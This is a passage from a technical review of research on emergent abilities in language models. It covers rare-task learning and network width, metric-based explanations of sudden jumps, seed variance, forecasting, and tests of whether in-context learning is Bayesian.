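In a wider network, common tasks interfere less with rare ones because the network has less left to learn about them. An example changes the network only to the extent that the network gets it wrong. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient from the common tasks is at most 2√(u₁δ), where u₁ is the highest utility among their features and δ is the common-task signal not yet captured. As δ shrinks, the common tasks stop changing the neurons, and the network can use the leftover neurons for rare tasks.

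One experiment tested this by changing the spacing of rare examples but not their number. The rare task disappeared from training for a set number of steps and then returned in one concentrated batch. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned a little from each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide ones retained enough to build on. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more.

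### Rare tasks planted in real training text

Occurrences of a natural task are hard to count, because the same task can be worded in many ways. Huang and colleagues therefore invented two tasks and inserted them into the training text of OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. The models differed mostly in width rather than depth.

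For both tasks, the researchers took 100 random tokens and assigned them the hidden values 0 to 99. An example of the comparison task is "address analyze pony", where "pony" is one of two arbitrary labels and means that the first word has the lower value. In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum reaches 100. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. The researchers put half of them in the training data and kept the other half for testing, so a model could pass the test only by working out the hidden values. The frequency of the tasks ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, a model saw about one example in every ten batches, or 5,000 in a full run.

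Larger models learned much rarer versions of both tasks, and they got both the training and the test examples right. Small models succeeded only when the tasks were common. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task more often showed grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and later, often suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Spreading the examples out helped here too. Loss on the task was lower with one example in every batch than with 100 examples every 100 batches, though the total was the same.

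#### Inside the models

Huang and colleagues then looked for signs of the same mechanism inside the models. In a model that had mastered the comparison task, the 100 tokens were arranged in order along a single direction in the first layer. Altering the model's internal state along that direction changed the answer as expected 96% of the time, so the model was using it. For modular addition, the corresponding features are wave-like patterns over the 100 values. Both kinds of feature appeared faster and more clearly in larger models and when the task was more frequent, and models that had them usually did well on the test.

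The gradient results are harder to interpret. The researchers inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. For the first-layer neurons most involved in the task, they measured how closely each training step pointed in the direction that would most improve performance on the task. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. On steps that included these examples, the score was 0.08 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.04 for the one with 300 million. On ordinary text alone, the score averaged almost exactly zero in the largest of the three models, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

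Huang and colleagues read this as less interference in larger models. But a positive score means that ordinary text happened to push the small model towards the task, so the evidence for interference is the wide variation between batches, not the average. Random directions also tend to overlap less in a larger model simply because it has more parameters. The loss curves are more direct evidence, since they show that larger models kept more of what they had learned between one set of examples and the next.

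These experiments don't confirm the claim about unlimited data, which Huang and colleagues proved only for their simple network. The smallest OLMo model saw up to about 30,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, so it had plenty of text by the usual standard, but a finite run can't rule out that it would succeed with more training. Huang and colleagues note that they didn't test larger or more heavily trained models, or tasks with more extreme frequencies. They varied complexity only in the simple network, because they had no good way to define it for language. They regard their account as one part of the explanation, alongside limits on what small models can represent and large models' more efficient learning from data.

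### What a small model lacks

Skill-by-skill accounts supply a missing part of Jiang's theory. In the two-part error bound, scale reduces the model's own estimation error, but the theory doesn't specify how large that error is for a particular task. Utility gives a rule of thumb that the error should disappear first on common, simple tasks. It also gives different tasks different thresholds, which Jiang's second regime requires but doesn't explain. The two accounts can even use the same set of hidden causes, if we treat a skill as the latent variable θ and assume that a prompt reveals which skill it calls for.

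The accounts disagree about why a small model fails. A clearer prompt should help if the model has trouble inferring the intention, but not if it never learned the skill. Huang and colleagues' simple network is told which task each example belongs to, so it has nothing to infer, yet narrow networks still fail on the rare tasks. There is also little to infer when a model is asked to add three-digit numbers.

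The two accounts also differ on what more data can do. Jiang's requires parameters and data to grow together, and doesn't specify which abilities a model of fixed size would lack. On Huang and colleagues' account, a small model misses the rare and complex tasks, and might never learn them even with unlimited text. Developers could still teach it such a task by making the task more common in training, but the model would lose some weaker features of other tasks. More examples would also raise the task's prior probability under Bayes' rule, so success after such a change wouldn't by itself show which account is right. Distinguishing them would require testing the model on prompts that leave no doubt about the task.

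Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it is needed to predict the training text. For addition, that would mean counting written sums, shop receipts, football scores and ages worked out from birth dates, then deciding how many features they all share. Huang and colleagues avoided having to make such estimates by inventing tasks whose frequency they could set.

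## The view that the jumps come from how ability is measured

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score answers, while the models themselves improve gradually. They dispute an assumption of the theories covered so far, which try to explain why some abilities appear late.

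### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose that the correct answer to a question is L tokens long, and that a model gets each token right with probability p. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^{L}$$

| Probability of getting each token right | Accuracy, 1 token | Accuracy, 5 tokens | Accuracy, 10 tokens |
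|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.9 on each token raises the ten-token score by only 0.35, while the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 0.55.

The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so accuracy on an answer of L tokens is e^(−Lℓ), where ℓ is the average loss per token. Halving the loss therefore replaces the accuracy with its square root. For a ten-token answer and a starting p of 0.5, four halvings raise the accuracy from 0.001 to 0.03, 0.18, 0.42 and 0.65. If the loss follows a power law, each halving requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor. On the usual graph, with model size on a logarithmic scale, the score would stay near zero and then climb steeply, although nothing in the model had changed abruptly.

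Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a hundred questions about nine times out of ten, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all. The rise also looks steeper if researchers have tested only a few large models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommend scores that give partial credit. One is token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly L(1 − p), which for ten tokens gives 5, 1 and 0.1 for the three rows of the table. In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda compares partial credit with school marking, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still earns some of the marks.

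Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument, because the answer is often a single letter. A model gets no credit for a question until it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, so it could double that probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and still score nothing if a wrong option had 0.45. The Brier score avoids this jump by measuring the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

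The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which the paper acknowledges is false. If a model gets 90% of tokens right because it answers nine questions in ten perfectly and gets every token wrong on the tenth, its exact-match score is 0.9, not the 0.35 the formula gives for ten-token answers. The more a model's errors cluster in particular questions, the less exact-match scoring distorts its progress.

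### Tests on arithmetic, a large benchmark and images

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model was above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

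This is good evidence that small models were making progress that the usual score did not show. It is weaker evidence that the progress was smooth, because there was no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. A sudden change in that range would look much the same as a gradual one.

They then examined BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 main metrics showed signs of emergence on any task. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand. These counts are limited evidence that the metrics cause the jumps. Some of the 39 metrics are specialised, such as scores for gender bias, and if most tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grading, most jumps will occur under those two metrics whatever the cause. Changing the metric on a fixed set of tasks is a better test. Google's LaMDA models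 showed jumps on several tasks under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

Chance may also account for some of the cases. The paper multiplies about 220 tasks by 40 metrics and 10 model families and gets roughly a million combinations. The correct product is about 88,000, which is still enough for a few to look emergent by accident.

The last set of experiments deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. As networks that compressed and reconstructed small photographs grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff rose sharply at a certain size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single characters but seemed to jump when they had to get several in a row right. A metric can therefore produce a jump by itself. These experiments don't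 show that metrics produced the jumps in language models, and the paper doesn't claim that language models can never have emergent abilities.

The argument also assumes that p rises smoothly on the task. The scaling law for average loss does not guarantee this, and Wang and colleagues found abrupt drops in the loss on individual tokens. Slides from a Stanford seminar, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), also question whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of per-token probabilities.

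### Late rises under continuous metrics

Some jumps also appear under continuous metrics, which suggests that the choice of metric doesn't cause all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at intervals on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss had fallen far enough, then climbed. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, did the same. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found late rises under a probability-based score, on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

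In Du and colleagues' experiment, however, the Brier score improved even while the models were still guessing. They point out that this needn't mean progress on the task, because the Brier score also depends on how a model divides its probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.25. If it puts the other 0.75 on a single wrong option, its Brier score is 1.125. If it spreads the 0.75 evenly over the three wrong options, the score is 0.75, which is better, although the right option's probability hasn't changed. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA may partly reflect a decline in this kind of overconfidence.

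A defender of the metric explanation could turn to a different continuous measure, the log-probability of the right answer among all possible tokens. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, shows that this measure tracks scale closely. The study covered five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured the correlation between a model's score and its training computation. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used this log-probability as the score. When they rescaled the probabilities to compare only the options on offer, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting the rescaled probabilities to accuracy lowered the share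 again, and using the Brier score didn't restore it.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4, it will choose correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrongly if one of them has it all. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. Averaging over many questions doesn't help, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to beating the right one.

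This finding limits the 2023 argument. Continuous metrics don't always make performance predictable, although the earlier paper suggested they would, and the one measure that does follow scale closely may not measure the ability. A model that hasn't learned that a letter comes next might give A, B, C and D a probability of 0.001 each. Once it has learned the format, it might give each of them 0.25. Its log-probability for the right letter has then risen by 5.5 nats, but it still picks that letter no more often than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases, so part of the smooth improvement is probably of this kind.

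### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks with reported jumps. They sorted the questions by difficulty and scored each one by the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, ignoring how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. On hard questions, performance got worse with scale and then better. On easy questions, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time, at about the scale where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

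Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain traps that only a somewhat capable model falls into. One MMLU question asks where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct one. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a pattern in which a neural network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

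At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Wu and Lo graded difficulty by how well the models below the jump had done. If the smallest models spread their probability evenly and somewhat larger ones develop a baseless preference for the first option, questions whose right answer comes first will count as easy and the others as hard. As the preference grows, scores rise on the easy questions and fall on the hard ones. When still larger models start to use real knowledge and drop the preference, both trends reverse. One of the paper's examples from the easiest group fits this explanation. Asked roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, smaller models gave the options 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% average probabilities of 0.44, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.09. That looks more like a preference for the first option, or for big numbers, than knowledge of public opinion.

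Either way, models below a jump are changing even when their average score isn't. In the same study, the rise under Wu and Lo's continuous score became smooth on a test of questions in Persian but stayed sharp on MMLU and arithmetic.

### Two outcomes at one model size

Nearly all of these studies trained one model at each size, so the effect of size can't be separated from luck in their results. A random number called the seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums, others failing, and few in between.

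This can produce a jump even when there is no critical size. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. The average over many runs rises steadily. But a laboratory that trains one model at each size will see failures followed by a success, at a point that depends partly on luck, and may conclude that the ability needs a model of that size. In the addition experiment, the most common result jumped abruptly while the average rose more gradually.

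Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously, and still found two groups, so exact-match scoring didn't create the clusters. They did find one real threshold, at three layers. No model with fewer layers could handle the longer sums, and at three a group of successful runs suddenly appeared. This was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the visible jump overstated how large a model had to be.

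Training large models from 80 seeds would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by taking a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replacing its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and training it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 versions scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, they all scored about 25% or more. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%. The smaller model's split at 10% was also statistically significant in the loss on the answers, but its training loss formed a single smooth cluster. Models that predicted text equally well overall could therefore score very differently on the task, although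 the difference here was mostly whether they had learned to answer with a letter.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed similar splits in language models trained from scratch. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart out of 143,000. Because the answer is one token, this probability is p itself, so exact-match scoring can't be responsible for the jump. The jump came at different times for different seeds and tended to come earlier in larger models. It occurred in all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters,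 but some of the smaller models never showed it.

The leap seems to come from a change in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights over those tokens. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues applied the patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the version of the model saved just after the leap to the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is strong evidence that these patterns were what the earlier version lacked.

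They also trained small transformers on an artificial problem in which each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits. The loss stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the model found the right inputs for another output. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right inputs from the start, the model learned almost at once and without plateaus.

All of this concerns small models and simple tasks, and the jumps occurred during training rather than between model sizes. The average over random seeds could still change smoothly with size. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody can yet tell in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

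### Forecasting a jump from below it

The first reason Wei gives in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* for why emergence matters is that it is hard to extrapolate from smaller models. But if an ability improves steadily while its score stays flat, small models should contain enough information to predict when the score will rise. Several groups have tried to extract that information.

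Snell and colleagues used finetuning, which means further training on examples of one task. They found that a finetuned model leaves chance level at a higher pretraining loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and that more finetuning data moves this point further. They modelled the loss E at which the rise begins as

$$E(m)=k\,(\log m)^{a}+c$$

where m is the number of finetuning examples and k, a and c are fitted constants. Setting m to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for a model without finetuning.

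They fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved during training, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which scores began to rise. That tolerance is fairly generous, since by the researchers' own conversion for another model family, LLaMA 2, a drop of 0.15 nats corresponds to going from 70 to about 325 billion parameters. The forecasts also worked only a short way ahead, up to 4.3 times the computation on MMLU, 3.9 times on grade-school mathematics problems, 2.3 times on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. For APPS, a hard programming test on which all the LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero, they forecast that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger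 LLaMA 2 model to check this on.

Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged them, and converted the result to accuracy. On three tasks, this predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy. But they located each jump by eye on the full graph and then fitted the curves to the models just below it, which a forecaster who didn't know where the jump was couldn't have done.

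*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest-range result. The researchers made the test easier by small degrees until even weak models scored above zero. One kind of hint shows the model the first part of a worked solution. In terms of p^L, if a solution has ten equally hard steps and the model sees five of them, its chance of success rises from p¹⁰ to p⁵, or from 0.001 to 0.03 when p is 0.5. Real solutions were less regular, and this kind of hint did little until the model had seen most of the solution. A second kind shows the solution with random words hidden. A third mixes the model's preferences for each next token with those of a stronger model that has the solution in its prompt.

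Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint, H, and the researchers fitted one formula to hints and training computation C together:

$$\text{accuracy}=\max\!\big(F,\;a+(b-a)\,\sigma(\beta_1\log_{10}C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, F is the floor at which weak models perform, and the other letters are fitted constants. Because the formula adds hints and computation together, a given increase in H has the same effect as multiplying computation by a fixed factor. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

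The main trial used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe and between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, and hints from the stronger model, to predict the score of the largest model, trained with a thousand times as much computation, on grade-school mathematics problems. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all the model families and three tests, their method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for the standard method.

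These forecasts have limits too. The method needs worked solutions, and the long-range version also needs a stronger model that uses the same tokens. The main results leave out tests on which every model scored zero, so they don't measure how often the method would predict a rise that never comes. The average error for the Delphi series was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over several seeds at each size, but 10.2 with a single seed. Training settings such as the learning rate can make forecasts even less reliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried different settings on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 16 combinations per size they couldn't fit a reliable scaling law even for pretraining loss, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

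Still, the success with hints supports Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's main claim for the tasks it covers. If small models had made no progress on the mathematics problems, their scores with hints could hardly have predicted how a model with a thousand times the computation would perform.

### What a hidden-intention theory would need

Jiang's theory offers a bound that tightens smoothly with scale, and no point at which abilities should begin. If the jumps come from scoring, it doesn't need one. Take a clearly worded question with only one right answer, so that the ideal reader gives every token of the answer a probability of 1. The model's excess loss on each token is then −ln p. Writing Δₖ for its average on questions of this kind,

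$$\text{accuracy}\approx e^{-L\Delta_k}$$

Accuracy passes one half when Δₖ falls to 0.69/L, which is 0.14 nats for a five-token answer and 0.07 for a ten-token one. Longer answers would therefore become reliable later, and the theory would need only a smooth bound to explain the jumps. But the hidden intentions would then add nothing to the explanation, because any theory in which Δₖ falls smoothly would predict the same jumps, with or without intentions.

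If some of the jumps are real, as the late rises in probability and the two-cluster results suggest, the theory needs an added mechanism. Jiang assumes that training finds the best-fitting model. But Zhao and colleagues' runs used the same model size and data, and the Qwen runs also had similar training losses, yet some runs learned the task and others didn't. The theory would have to explain what a successful run acquires and why larger models acquire it more often. The 40-digit sums are even harder to explain because they were longer than anything in the training data, so a model could match the training distribution exactly and still give any answer to them.

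Learning which earlier words matter is one candidate for the missing mechanism, and it would fit well with the idea of inferring an intention. A model that hasn't learned this has to rely on its prior, however much evidence the prompt contains. Its guess about the writer's intention could improve suddenly once the right attention pattern forms. Larger models have more attention heads, and in Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, adding heads made these patterns easier to learn. Neither Jiang nor Xie and colleagues include a step like this. Their main results are about a model that already gives every word of the prompt its proper weight.

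## Do trained models infer hidden causes as Bayes' rule requires?

Most of the theorems by Jiang and by Xie and colleagues assume an exact model, whose predictions automatically follow Bayes' rule. Real models are only approximate, so we need experiments to find out whether their predictions follow it too.

The most direct experiment is to train a small model on data with known hidden causes and compare its predictions with the exact posterior. Researchers can also check whether the model's activations encode that posterior. Nobody knows the hidden causes behind a large language model's training text, so researchers mostly test whether its predictions are coherent, for instance whether they stay the same when the examples in a prompt are reordered.

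### The martingale test

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and another that does so 20% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The posterior probability that it is the first coin is now 0.8, so its next toss lands heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

Suppose an observer imagines the second toss before predicting the third. With probability 0.68 the imagined toss is heads, and the prediction rises to 0.765. With probability 0.32 it is tails, and the prediction falls to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, which is 0.68 again. Imagined tosses contain no information about the coin, so they can't change the prediction on average. A sequence of predictions with this property is a martingale. If the predictions moved to 0.85 and 0.55 instead, they would average 0.75, and the observer would have become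 surer of heads without any new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this into a test for language models. After n observations, a model's prediction for the next one should equal its prediction for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)\quad\text{for every }k$$

The property follows from exchangeability, which means that a sequence has the same probability in any order. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it behaves like independent draws given some hidden cause θ, such as a coin's bias. A model that fails the test therefore isn't treating the examples as independent draws given one hidden cause.

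Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. They used three kinds of artificial data:

- coin tosses with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- short texts about patients, half of whom had a symptom, where the disease had a probability of 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it

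Each model continued the data many times. One statistic measured whether the average generated value drifted as the continuations went on. Another measured whether each value was as strongly related to more distant values as to the next one, which should be true if only the hidden cause connects them. A model failed if its result fell outside the 95% range for a Bayesian model sampled in the same way.

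After 50 observed coin tosses, most models stayed within the range for the next 25 tosses they generated, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent over 100 generated tosses. On the normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed within 50 generated values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient data.

A third statistic measured uncertainty. If a model infers a coin's bias, its different continuations should imply slightly different biases, and the spread of those biases should halve when the number of observed tosses quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly than that for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's spread was too narrow when it had seen only a few tosses. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

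### What a failed test rules out

Some of the drift could come from small errors that accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each toss, it has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 tosses and 63% within 100. Falck and colleagues expected this, so they kept the sequences short and removed outliers. Accumulated errors are a less convincing explanation for the failures on normally distributed numbers, which occurred within 50 values.

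The test also assumes that order shouldn't matter, but in ordinary text it usually does. Suppose an observer knows that a coin currently lands heads 70% of the time, but has learned from similar lists of tosses that at each toss the coin has a 0.5% chance of being permanently replaced by a fair one. The probability of heads k tosses ahead is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.995ᵏ, which is 0.70 for the next toss, 0.68 for the 25th and 0.62 for the 100th. This observer follows Bayes' rule perfectly but fails the test, because the predictions drift a little over short stretches and more over long ones.

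An exact model of Jiang's artificial language would also fail the test. The writer in that language keeps the same intention only half the time, so the next message and the one after it have different distributions. The test therefore doesn't bear on Jiang's general account of text, but it is relevant to the treatment of prompts, where Jiang, like Xie and colleagues, assumes that the examples share a single hidden cause.

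Falck and colleagues go too far when they say that a failing model follows no reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning. A language model's next-token probabilities always define one distribution over whole texts, and the model conditions on the text so far in the ordinary sense. Failing the test means that this distribution treats the 51st toss and the 100th differently. That is still a serious fault if a user wants them treated alike, as when a drug company uses a model to fill in the outcomes of missing patients, which is the paper's example.

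Defenders of the Bayesian view can't simply appeal to a richer hidden cause, though, because any distribution over texts is a mixture over some hidden variable, even if that variable is just the text itself. The claim that a model is Bayesian therefore has no content until someone specifies the hidden variable.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) assumes a weaker symmetry, in which the order of a sequence matters only through the number of times each token follows each other token. If every token keeps recurring, then by a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem, the sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden table of transition probabilities and then followed it. A model could fail the original martingale test and still be Bayesian about that table.

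Later studies found drift at the start instead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each earlier answer left in the prompt. On a CommonsenseQA question, Llama's average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The early drift lowered Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 50% when the researchers pooled the answers in these sequences, compared with 78% when it answered once in the usual way. Starting each sequence with five independently drawn answers brought accuracy back to 78%. *Position* (2025) reports a similar early drift in prior-fitted networks, which are transformers trained on artificial datasets to make Bayesian predictions.

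But passing the martingale test is weak evidence of inference, because a program that ignored the question and picked each new answer at random from its earlier ones would also pass. Kim and colleagues note that the test is only a necessary condition, and that reducing the drift didn't always make the models' probabilities more accurate.

### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail these tests but argue that the tests measure the wrong thing. The training loss doesn't directly penalise a model for changing its predictions when the same examples are reordered, so they ask how much the order effects add to the loss.

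Let b be the exact Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

$$\text{average over } g \text{ of } \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

The quantity J is the price of using one arbitrary order, and it is zero for a model that ignores order.

In measurements on Qwen2.5 models, the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.020 bits per toss from the Bayesian prediction after 256 coin tosses. Averaging its predictions over different orders of the tosses reduced the gap to about 0.002 bits, so most of the discrepancy came from the ordering.

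A model could get this close by copying the observed frequencies, which converge to the Bayesian prediction as the data grow but differ from it when data are scarce. After the four digits 0, 1, 1, 2, a predictor that copies frequencies gives the digit 3 a probability of zero, while the Bayesian predictor that Chlon and colleagues use gives it 1/12. With four examples of this kind, the Qwen model's averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the copied frequencies by 0.76 bits. They were no closer to the Bayesian predictions than to those of a rule that adds one to every count, but that rule is also Bayesian, with a different prior.

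Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to the part of a transformer that encodes each token's position. Small transformers trained on coin tosses without position information gave the same prediction for every order, apart from rounding error. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the position count at each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21, although the loss rose slightly. On MMLU questions, reordering the examples usually changed the probability of the correct answer by only a percentage point or two, whereas Xie and colleagues' small transformers were far more sensitive to order.

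This answers part of the objection. The models' predictions are close to Bayesian ones for a single toss, which is what the loss measures. But if a model is 0.02 bits off at every toss, the discrepancy adds up to 2 bits over 100 generated tosses, which a test on long sequences would easily detect. So these results are compatible with Falck and colleagues'. Both concern counting tasks, where a few running totals are enough for a perfect prediction, and inferring what a writer means takes much more than that.

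### Belief states inside the network

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior itself inside small transformers.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence begins gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. The observer's probabilities over the hidden positions are called a belief state. If the first digit is 0, it was the fixed 0 with probability 2/3 and a random digit with probability 1/3. If the next digit is 1, the observer knows that a random digit comes next. The observer should consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next both at the start and after seeing 0 then 1, but the belief states differ. In the second case the observer also knows that the digit after next will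 be 0.

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on another three-state process, for which repeated use of Bayes' rule arranges these points in a fractal. They then examined the residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this model) that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each token. A linear map from these numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal, even on inputs they hadn't used to fit the map. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal wasn't produced by the map alone.

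Another process emitted two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they were equal. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. The researchers compared the distances between points inside the network with the distances between the true belief states and found an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). For distances between next-token predictions, R² was only 0.31. The network was keeping information that it would need only for later tokens. This information was split across several layers.

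These processes had three to five hidden states and at most three different tokens. In natural language, the number of possible hidden states would far exceed the size of the residual stream, so a model could only store beliefs about them in compressed form. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule or uses them to predict.

Chlon and colleagues found some evidence that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model uses its internal record of coin-toss counts to make predictions. They ran the model on pairs of coin-toss prompts with different counts, and copied a small part of its internal state from the first prompt into the second. This moved the prediction for the second prompt about 88% of the way towards the prediction for the first, while copying randomly chosen parts had no effect.

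### Small transformers against exact answers

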